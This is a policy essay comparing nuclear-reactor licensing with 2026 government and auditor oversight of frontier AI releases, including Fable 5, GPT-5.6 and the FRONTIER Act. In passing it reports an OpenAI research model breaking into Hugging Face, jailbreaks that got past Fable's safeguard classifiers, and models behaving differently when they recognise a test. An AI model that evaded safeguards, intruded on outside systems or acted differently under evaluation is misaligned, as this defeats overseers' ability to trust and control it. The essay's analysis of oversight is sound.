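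Amodei also argues that a careful company improves its competitors, in what he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He tells critics who want development stopped that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

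Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic is running two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence, and draws its competitors into both. He considers even the best current practices woefully inadequate, so he thinks copying them does little to make up for the extra speed. He wants companies to remain liable for harm but thinks liability isn't enough on its own, because the incentives are misaligned.

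The developers have shown restraint. OpenAI accepted roughly 20 percent more computing overhead for its new monitoring, and it stopped some training for two weeks in August, before the September halt. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. OpenAI's pauses came after a breach or an alarming test result. Stopping is easier in those cases, as it was with Vogtle's broken pump motor, than after a result that is only slightly worrying, particularly when a competitor may release its own model that week, a pressure reactor operators seldom face.

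Both companies support regulation. Amodei wants a federal law that requires risk assessments, testing and auditing, leaves states free to go further in most areas, and doesn't protect a company from liability just because it complied. OpenAI supports mandatory national safety requirements, and its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before deployment. Such evaluations would inform the developer's decision, but the developer would still make it unless the law forbade release until the evaluators agreed.

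## Government approval of frontier models

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked for AI developers, suggested that governments could require a licence before a company deployed a frontier model widely, and perhaps before it trained one. The company would first assess the risks and let outsiders examine the model. This would be release by consent, as at Darlington and Flamanville. The paper also warned that licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers more than the risks justified.

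The United States did not adopt the idea. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump rescinded a Biden-era rule that made developers send the government their safety test results. In June 2026 the same administration restricted two leading models within two weeks, one by order and one by request. In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) call this a striking reversal.

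### What the June 2026 order asks for

Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. The order (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026) gave federal agencies 60 days to set up two things.

One was a classified set of tests of what AI models can do in cyberattack and defence, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic intelligence, decides which models are covered after consulting other officials. The other was a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get it early.

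The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to those partners, so the public may wait longer. Thirty days is the maximum, and there is no minimum. An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

The order gives nobody the power to block a release. Section 3(c) rules out using it to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order doesn't specify what happens if government testers find something alarming on day 29. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, the administration could not lawfully have required approval on its own, because that would need a statute and the order invokes none.

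On paper, this is closest to release by notice and waiting period, but a developer can decline to take part, and a government objection has no legal force under this order. During the 96-hour holds at Nine Mile Point, the reactor's operator had to wait, and the NRC could tell it to stop. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the scheme could also miss risks if officials define covered models too narrowly or the review is too short.

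The order also leaves out models that a company uses only internally, like the OpenAI research model that broke into Hugging Face in July.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Mythos 5 uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners for defensive work. Fable's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with cyberattacks. The US government, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and private testers helped attack these safeguards for thousands of hours before launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

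At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the government that barred every foreign national from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

The Commerce Department issued the letter under its export rules as an "is informed" notice, which tells one company in confidence that it now needs a licence to export something. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis novel and uncertain. The department cited a rule on military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but applied the ban to foreigners in general. It is also doubtful that answering a question over the internet exports a model. The user never receives the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and the department has long treated cloud computing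 as a service outside these rules. The department's best reply is probably that a rival could copy the model by training another on huge numbers of its answers. At least one company sued over the order on 23 June.

The letter gave no specific reason. Anthropic later learned that the government had seen a report by Amazon researchers describing a jailbreak, a prompting method that gets round a model's safeguards. Accounts of its seriousness differ widely. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the technique made Fable find some software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. It adds that every other model Anthropic tried, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. But Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround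 that opened the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Amazon wouldn't discuss the details. Anthropic's account is more specific and names the models it compared, but Anthropic had the most to gain from playing the problem down.

The company trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day.

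Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to models and safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to supply staff and computing power for government tests. The law firm Steptoe, in *The Weekly Inference*, treats such commitments as conditions of Fable's return. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

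While the controls lasted, Anthropic needed an agency's consent to release Fable, just as Davis-Besse's operator needed the NRC's consent to restart the reactor. But the NRC gave the operator a checklist and explained it at public meetings, whereas Anthropic had to work out from a conversation and another company's report what it was supposed to fix.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but it began with a small group of customers at the government's request. Two White House offices made the request, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also spoke to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

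Nobody cited a law. The reason, according to an unnamed source, was that the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that the strongest version had found bugs and some building blocks of attacks in two web browsers but had not produced a complete working attack on its own, which left it below OpenAI's Critical level. OpenAI's own criteria therefore allowed the model's release with strong safeguards. The government evidently used a different standard, which it did not publish.

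The government also influenced who could use the model. OpenAI described the process to Roytburg and Nolan as sharing names and receiving feedback. Park reports in *The Federal Gate* that Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer", and puts the first group at about 20 organisations. A nuclear regulator decides how much power a reactor may produce, but not which towns get the electricity.

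CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release (*Scoop*, 2026), and OpenAI announced a general release for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official denied that the administration had given approval, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide the timing and scope of their releases. Reuters could not immediately verify that the department had approved anything (*OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports*, 2026).

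### The unpublished framework

The voluntary framework was due on 1 August. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that it was complete, and on 4 August officials went through it with more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies present agreed to the arrangement.

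Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported, citing three sources, that the White House had decided to show the framework only to participating companies. The White House had not published the text by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It still had not done so by 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) asked which models the framework covered.

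There is a fair argument for keeping the tests secret. A developer that knows the questions can train a model to do well or badly on them, and a detailed benchmark for hacking may teach people to hack. That argument doesn't extend to the procedure, because publishing the deadlines, the official in charge and the consequences of a bad result would not help an attacker. The executive order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). However, an official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone".

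Outsiders know about the framework from people briefed on the meetings. In August, they told Axios for a second *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had argued against early restrictions on open models, saying these models increase competition and help defenders.

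Leaving out open models is hard to reconcile with using hold points for irreversible steps. Anthropic could switch Fable off within hours of receiving a letter, but a company that has published a model's weights can't take them back. The gap in coverage may matter little if open models remain well behind the best closed ones, but it will matter more once an open model reaches the level at which officials restricted Fable.

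### Voluntary in law, less so in practice

When Trump signed the order, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in his administration, predicted that it would work as compulsory licensing. In *What Should Be Done*, a Hyperdimensional essay from later that June, he argued that events had proved him right. He has an interest in the outcome, since he was about to join OpenAI. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, reached the same conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, arguing that no single step amounts to licensing but the steps together do. After seeing what had happened to Anthropic, OpenAI had good reason to treat the next request as a demand.

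The White House's reply describes the order correctly, and no law prevented OpenAI from launching GPT-5.6 on 26 June. But OpenAI, which had planned an open launch and said publicly that it disliked the arrangement, still waited until the government's tests and meetings were over. Entergy waited in much the same way at Vermont Yankee, but it knew the limits beforehand and had drawn the curves itself.

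| Arrangement | What the rule allows | How it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary access for up to 30 days, with no power to object | On paper, a weak form of release by notice and waiting period |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 to 30 June | No access for foreigners without a licence | Release by consent, imposed after launch |
| GPT-5.6, 26 June to 9 July | Nothing required | Internal release in law, close to release by consent in practice |
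| Framework of August 2026 | Voluntary, with unpublished terms | Unknown |
| Licensing as proposed in 2023 | No wide deployment without a licence | Release by consent |

Both models were on general release by 9 July, almost a month before officials finished the framework. Ball had wrongly expected the government to refuse every request for general release until it had a safety standard. These approvals make the arrangement less restrictive than he feared but no more predictable, because a developer still can't tell from either case what evidence would have been enough.

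Only a company's refusal to take part would show how voluntary the framework is. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Yicai that a developer cannot realistically refuse once the White House considers its model a national security risk. Two cases support that view, but both predate the framework, and one rested on export rules that a court might reject.

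### Criteria and reasons compared with Canada and France

The approvals at Darlington took two to six days, while the American restrictions lasted 18 days for Fable and 13 for GPT-5.6, so the American process was not extraordinarily slow for a first attempt. The two processes differed more in what each side knew beforehand and what the public could read afterwards.

| | Canada and France | United States, June and July 2026 |
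|---|---|---|
| Criteria | The operator knows before it applies which evidence it must supply | No published criteria for either model |
| Who decides | A named official signs each consent | The Commerce Department for Fable, and several offices for GPT-5.6 |
| Reasons | The regulator publishes its decision with the grounds for it | A confidential letter without specifics for Fable, and a denial that anyone had approved GPT-5.6 |
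| Unfinished work | Open items appear in the file, sometimes with dates | Anthropic published its own commitments, and the government published no list |

A reader of the Canadian letters can learn that Ramzi Jammal allowed Darlington 4 to exceed 35 percent power on 7 March 2026, and can ask him about the deferred work, although the letters are short and omit most of the questions that staff asked. For GPT-5.6, the government denies that there was a decision, so nobody has to defend one. According to Gao, the White House had not put any one department or official in charge by August. Gao names the national cyber director and the secretaries of the Treasury and Commerce as joint leaders. After Chernobyl, the Soviet commission complained about this same arrangement, in which several bodies can delay something and none is responsible for the result.

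Part of the problem is that the field has no agreed criteria to publish. Shortly before Fable returned, Anthropic announced that it had started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreaks. Its draft scores each one on four questions:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
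- how easily someone could find it.

Under such a scale, Anthropic would have had to argue that the Amazon technique scored low on the first question because weaker models could do the same, and Commerce would have had to explain why it disagreed. The companies being judged are writing the scale, just as General Electric's engineers wrote the Level 1 and Level 2 criteria for their own reactors. This is tolerable if a government body checks the scale before anyone needs to use it.

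### What CAISI and AISI can test

Government testers mostly examine what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold up against attack. OpenAI and Anthropic have given CAISI and its predecessor access to new models before release since 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to do the same in May 2026, by which time CAISI had completed 40 evaluations, according to Senx AI's *Daily AI News* (2026).

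CAISI can't refuse a release. It tested both Fable and GPT-5.6, but its parent department lifted the controls on Fable, and OpenAI formally decided when to launch GPT-5.6. CAISI's role resembles an NRC inspector's, except that the inspector works for an agency with clear legal power to order a shutdown.

AISI has even less leverage over American companies. On the day Fable launched, Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team (staff who attack a system to find its weaknesses), announced that the institute had built a jailbreak "within a few hours of access". The jailbreak made the model give malicious answers to single questions. After two more days of work, the testers could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task, and Davies described substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak, which would work across a wide range of harmful requests. Anthropic released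 the model anyway. SiliconANGLE (2026), which quoted Davies's posts, could not establish whether AISI's results contributed to the export order three days later.

Anthropic had already warned that some jailbreaks were inevitable, and it relied on monitoring to catch people who used them. That may have been reasonable, but Anthropic weighed the result alone, and the institute's only sanction was to publish it. At Flamanville, a comparable result would have gone into a file that an official had to consider before the next step.

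AISI may also get access to models later than it does now. In September 2026, developers were asked to let US agencies see new models before AISI does. If the launch date stays the same, each day that US agencies go first leaves AISI one less day to test, and AISI needed two extra days to turn a simple jailbreak of Fable into a more dangerous one. Conner also lists, among the framework's open questions, whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments at all. The Fable letter shows how abruptly such sharing could end, since a ban on access by any foreign national would also cover most of AISI's staff.

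A second institute is useful partly because it doesn't answer to the first one's government. CAISI is part of the department that restricted Fable, and that department's secretary then announced Fable's approval. A finding that the original safeguards were good enough would have embarrassed CAISI's superiors. Anthropic says CAISI concluded more or less that, which is to CAISI's credit, but it would be better for CAISI to say so itself.

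### Proposals for a legal power to block

Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, even though it objected to the Fable order. It asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Conner proposes that Congress give the president a temporary power to restrict a model. The government would have to disclose each restriction, courts could review it, and Congress might be able to overturn it. He mentions the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts. The Congressional Research Service cites another bill, H.R. 6356, that would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment.

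A licence requirement prevents a company from releasing its model until the agency approves it, but a power to block leaves open whether the company may release the model when an overworked agency has not yet replied. If a bill doesn't settle this, whoever writes the procedure will make the most important choice.

A government that approves frontier models also has to define which ones need review. Many earlier proposals set a threshold for the computing power used in training, because officials can measure it before training starts. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts that as a first screen but not as a definition of risk. Developers can stay just under a threshold, later models need less computing power for the same ability, and a small amount of further training can change what a model does without crossing the threshold. It recommends combining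 the threshold with tests of dangerous abilities, checks for significant later changes, and a power to update the criteria. France issues reactor consents that lapse when the plant changes, and a similar rule would suit models that developers revise after approval.

If American courts treat a model or its output as protected speech, a licensing law would probably need clear standards, quick decisions and prompt access to a judge, and the government would have to justify each refusal. The informal process of June 2026 had none of these.

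The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, proposes a smaller change within the voluntary scheme. Liu objects that the NSA director can both set the threshold and decide which models cross it, with no outside expert to catch a mistake. She suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. They already have secure facilities and experience in the field, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. Federal agencies would keep the final decision, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish criteria for trusted partners. Adding an outside assessor would make the review take longer.

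### Objections to giving officials the decision

**Political misuse** worries critics on both left and right. Conner imagines an administration secretly giving one party's national committee, but not the other's, early access to a powerful model before an election. The worry has some basis, because when Commerce restricted Fable, the Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic in court since February over the department's attempt to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Ball could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". The restriction on GPT-5.6 two weeks later suggests that officials were concerned about hacking and not only about Anthropic, although OpenAI received a polite request and Anthropic an order. Conner concedes that another administration might have acted similarly. The James Madison Institute, a free-market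 think tank in Florida, argues that later administrations will use even a well-meant choke point as a political tool, and prefers voluntary testing by CAISI.

Published criteria and court review would limit the risk of abuse but not remove it, since an official who wants to delay a disfavoured company can always ask for another test. Secrecy makes such delays much easier. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that it also favours the large companies that have read the framework, because a smaller developer can't prepare for rules it has never seen. A coalition from the left and right has asked for the framework's text, and five Democratic senators wrote to the White House before the August meeting to ask what criteria it used.

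**Lack of staff** may be the most serious practical objection. Ball knew of nobody in the administration with experience at a frontier developer. By his account, senior officials hired a head for CAISI who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, then fired him within days. The rest of the staff reportedly spent much of that spring under a stop-work order. CAISI was testing again by late June, with help from the companies' engineers. Anthropic has since promised to place its technical staff alongside government evaluators during tests. That helps in the short run, but evaluators who depend on the applicant's engineers and computers to run tests will find it hard to discover something the applicant has missed.

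Delay costs a developer proportionally more than it costs a reactor's owner. Ball says developers earn back much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasted four months, an invented figure, the 19 days for which Fable was unavailable would use up about 16 percent of it. The regulator's 15 days at Darlington 4 are about 0.1 percent of a 40-year working life. Ball adds that companies are building data centres to sell AI to the whole world, and that nobody would finance them to serve a hundred approved customers.

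He also argues that developers can learn which safeguards work only from large-scale use, so holding a model back may delay learning how to make it safe. Some reactor faults can also be discovered only through large-scale operation, but nuclear engineers responded by raising power in steps and examining the results at each one. OpenAI's two-week preview with about 20 customers could have served the same purpose, and the company planned to use it to find out whether its safeguards blocked legitimate work. The public record does not show whether the government learned anything from those two weeks or whether any result could have changed its mind.

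## Third-party auditors as the deciding body

Because CAISI cannot refuse a release and developers cannot judge their own models impartially, several lawmakers and researchers want private auditors to examine frontier developers. Under the plans that have progressed furthest, government would license these auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs), and developers would hire them. Other auditors already work inside Anthropic and OpenAI by agreement, but so far none of them can block a release.

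### Three jobs for an auditor

People who propose "independent audits" can mean different things. The auditor may just report its findings to the developer, an official or the public, while the developer still decides whether to release the model. Or the auditor's certificate may bring a legal benefit, such as protection in a lawsuit, which the developer gives up if it releases the model without the certificate. Or the auditor's refusal may block the release, as a Canadian or French official's refusal blocks a rise in reactor power. The EU gives private bodies this power over higher-risk medical devices, which manufacturers can't sell without a certificate.

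| Scheme | Who picks and pays the auditor | Who licenses it | What follows a bad finding | The auditor's job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (in Congress) | The developer | A new Under Secretary of Commerce | Recommended corrections, and referral to the Commerce Secretary if disaster is imminent | Reports |
| Connecticut pilot (enacted) | The developer, if it chooses to take part | The state's consumer protection commissioner | No certificate to show in a private lawsuit | Certificate with a small benefit |
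| California's SB 813 (failed) | The developer | The state attorney general | No shield from liability | Certificate with a large benefit |

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced this bill on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it went to House committees the same day, and it had moved no further by September. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the bill grew out of an earlier draft that would have had CAISI's director license the IVOs.

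The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require two kinds of audit. A developer that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, with revenue above $50 million, would have to hire a third party every year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. A developer that had spent at least $10 billion, with revenue above $5 billion, would also have to hire an IVO to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough.

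The IVO could see unredacted records, talk to staff and examine systems, including models that the developer uses only internally. The developer could impose security rules, but the IVO would have to describe in its report any serious limit on what it saw. At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. Its lead partner would sign each report and certify that it left out nothing important.

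The standard is much looser than a reactor's acceptance criterion. A developer passes if its model's expected benefits outweigh the expected catastrophic harm. Suppose an IVO expects a model to bring $200 billion in benefits and sees a 10 percent chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $100 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. Another IVO might put the chance at 25 percent and fail it. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate the real figures. The people who benefit from the model also may not be the ones harmed by a disaster.

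If the IVO found a serious weakness that was not an immediate danger, the developer would have 14 days to describe how it would address the weakness. The IVO would then have a week to judge whether that plan was enough. By day 30, the developer would send the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted report. It could release the model in the meantime. The bill doesn't explicitly require the developer to make the corrections, although the Under Secretary might be able to require some of them by regulation.

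The reports also come on a fixed schedule rather than with each release, so a developer could launch a model in the fourth month after a report without waiting for the next one. If the IVO decided that the new model invalidated its last conclusion, it would have a week to report that, and the model might have millions of users by then.

Only an imminent catastrophic risk could lead to a suspension. The IVO would have to refer the risk to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a new finding. A government official would therefore make the decision, much as senior NRC officials decide whether to act on an inspector's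 warning.

In one respect, the bill would improve on the government's handling of Fable 5 in June. Each order would have to include its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and the developer could get a quick hearing. Such an order would also be the only way a federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe.

### Certificates in Connecticut and California

Connecticut's AI bill became law on 27 May 2026, according to Boudjalis in *Connecticut's New AI Law*. *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), by the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, analyses the bill as amended in April. That version lets the consumer protection commissioner approve up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs) for a pilot running from July 2027 to June 2030. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for IVOs, describes the scheme as voluntary.

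An organisation that wants approval as an IVO chooses which risks it will check, and proposes what level of each is acceptable, how to measure it and what target a model should meet. The IVO therefore drafts its own standard, though the commissioner can reject it. The analysis describes no general right for the IVO to see a developer's records, so it would see only what its programme requires participants to show. A developer that misleads the IVO about something important loses the benefit of its certificate.

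That benefit is modest. If somebody sues over an injury or damaged property, the developer may show the court its certificate, but only if the IVO was approved to check for that kind of harm. A developer can't use the certificate if it acted recklessly or failed to make a correction the IVO required, and it can't use the certificate against the attorney general or a state agency. A company with a bad result could still release its model and would lose only a piece of evidence.

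Connecticut handles changes to a model better than many audit schemes do. Each IVO needs a procedure for reassessing a model after a material change to its training data or intended use, and for suspending the certificate if necessary. France has a similar rule for reactors. The commissioner can also withdraw approval from an IVO if a certified model causes the harm the programme was meant to prevent and that harm reveals a serious flaw in the IVO's methods.

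California's SB 813 would have let a developer earn protection from liability for harm by meeting the standards of a private organisation accredited by the attorney general, according to *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an Institute for Law and AI essay in AI Frontiers. The organisation would presumably have decided what it needed to see to apply its standards. The bill failed in the 2026 session.

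Such a shield makes a lenient auditor more valuable to its client and reduces the fear of lawsuits that might make the client careful. Connecticut's smaller reward does less damage if a certificate is wrong, but it may not persuade companies to take part.

### How much confidence an audit can give

An audit can mean a week of testing through a public website or months of reading internal records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much trust an audit's result deserves.

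| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on the company's information and mainly judges a particular system | The best existing practice, recommended for frontier AI generally |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
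| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted and covers more of the company's systems and decisions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Anthropic, for example, claims that the classifier it added to Fable 5 blocks the reported jailbreak. An auditor at the lowest level might test this by repeating the attack on a copy supplied by the company. At AAL-2, it might also read the records of the launch decision and check that customers get the same version. At AAL-4, it would need a way to be sure that nobody had swapped in a stronger classifier for the test.

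Nuclear regulators don't always reach the equivalent of AAL-4 either. FirstEnergy misled the NRC about Davis-Besse even though the NRC had inspectors at the plant. But an inspector who doubts a company's account of a reactor lid can eventually examine the metal, while an auditor has no comparably direct way to examine a model's intentions.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own tests rather than just confirm the company's. They also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change, because a model can change within days. Auditors would examine the whole company, since a model that no customer uses can still do harm. Many of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They therefore stand to benefit from more auditing, but they also know current practice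 first-hand.

Apollo Research, one of those organisations, has since pointed out that testing only the finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development (*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, 2026). Such tests can also miss risks that depend on the developer's monitoring and procedures, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it.

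### METR's team inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to do this with a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models.

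Anthropic gave the six members of the METR team company computers and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that they can use nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

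The first major result came on 5 November, from METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

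METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. An outside reader sees the estimate and METR's uncertainty, but has to trust METR for much of the reasoning. Under the FRONTIER Act, a government official would at least see the full version.

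This work seems to go beyond AAL-1, because METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on the whole company. But it still relied largely on Anthropic's records and its staff's explanations, so it falls well short of ruling out deception.

A month before Anthropic announced the details, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few people, is too close to the industry, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with close personal ties to a client would normally have to step aside.

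The complaint about staffing is weaker than it looks. METR's assessment took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, or roughly 1,100 hours, nearly as much as the NRC's reduced annual inspection baseline for a typical two-reactor site. METR spent all that time on a single question, though unlike the NRC it had no decades-old procedures to follow. Gyges is right about authority, which the comparison with banks overlooks. A bank supervisor works for a regulator that can punish the bank, whereas METR's team is there because Anthropic invited it.

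### OpenAI's shorter and narrower pilots

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer. In November the company announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the access much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners, since nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them, but agreed that the programme fell short of the promise. OpenAI has also set out procedures for settling disputes, declaring conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods.

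Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of the assessment in unusual detail. Transluce staff will spend six weeks from early December examining how well OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar faults. They can read the models' raw reasoning, selected internal tests and many records of past runs. OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse too much.

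Another term, which bars Transluce from publishing results about models that only OpenAI's staff can use, is harder to defend. Transluce will examine at least one such model, and the model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. If Transluce found signs of a similar problem, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report, but it could not tell the public.

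Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer arrangement, in which a team of six works inside OpenAI for four months. The team will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether training encourages this. Apollo, too, may publicly explain what limits it worked under.

### Compared with an NRC resident inspector

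| | NRC resident inspector | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The plant, its control room and its records, under federal law | Close to that of the company's own risk assessors | Selected models and records for six weeks |
| Publication | The NRC publishes its reports | Anthropic has no veto | Transluce controls its report but can't cover internal-only models |
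| Redaction | The NRC decides | Anthropic can require it, and METR can disclose that it did | OpenAI can request it, and Transluce can disclose whether it mattered |
| Pay | A government salary | No payment for the November assessment, but free use of models | No payment, but free computing |
| Power to stop work | None alone, but superiors can order a shutdown | None | None |

The embedded evaluators probably learn more about how a company reasons than a published NRC report reveals, and METR's redaction notice is franker than many official documents. But their access depends on the company's consent. A reactor's operator can't remove an inspector for being annoying, whereas an AI developer might refuse another pilot with an evaluator for that reason.

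Refusing payment therefore solves only part of the problem. METR is funded by donations, so it has no fee to lose, but it depends on companies for access and for free use of their models in its research. Access isn't enough either. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, stressed that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat. An auditor with staff-level access but no agreed method could spend months inside a company and produce little more than an opinion.

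### Who should hire the referee?

The Institute for Law and AI's essay objects that under all three legislative schemes, developers pick and pay their auditors. This gives an auditor a financial reason to keep the client happy.

As an invented example, suppose an auditor makes $10 million a year from one developer, and a harsh report raises the chance of losing the contract from 10 to 40 percent. The harsh report then has an expected cost of $3 million. If a lenient report had a 1 percent chance of ending in a disaster that cost the auditor a licence worth $100 million, its expected cost would be only $1 million. Even an entirely honest auditor could feel this pressure toward leniency when a result is borderline.

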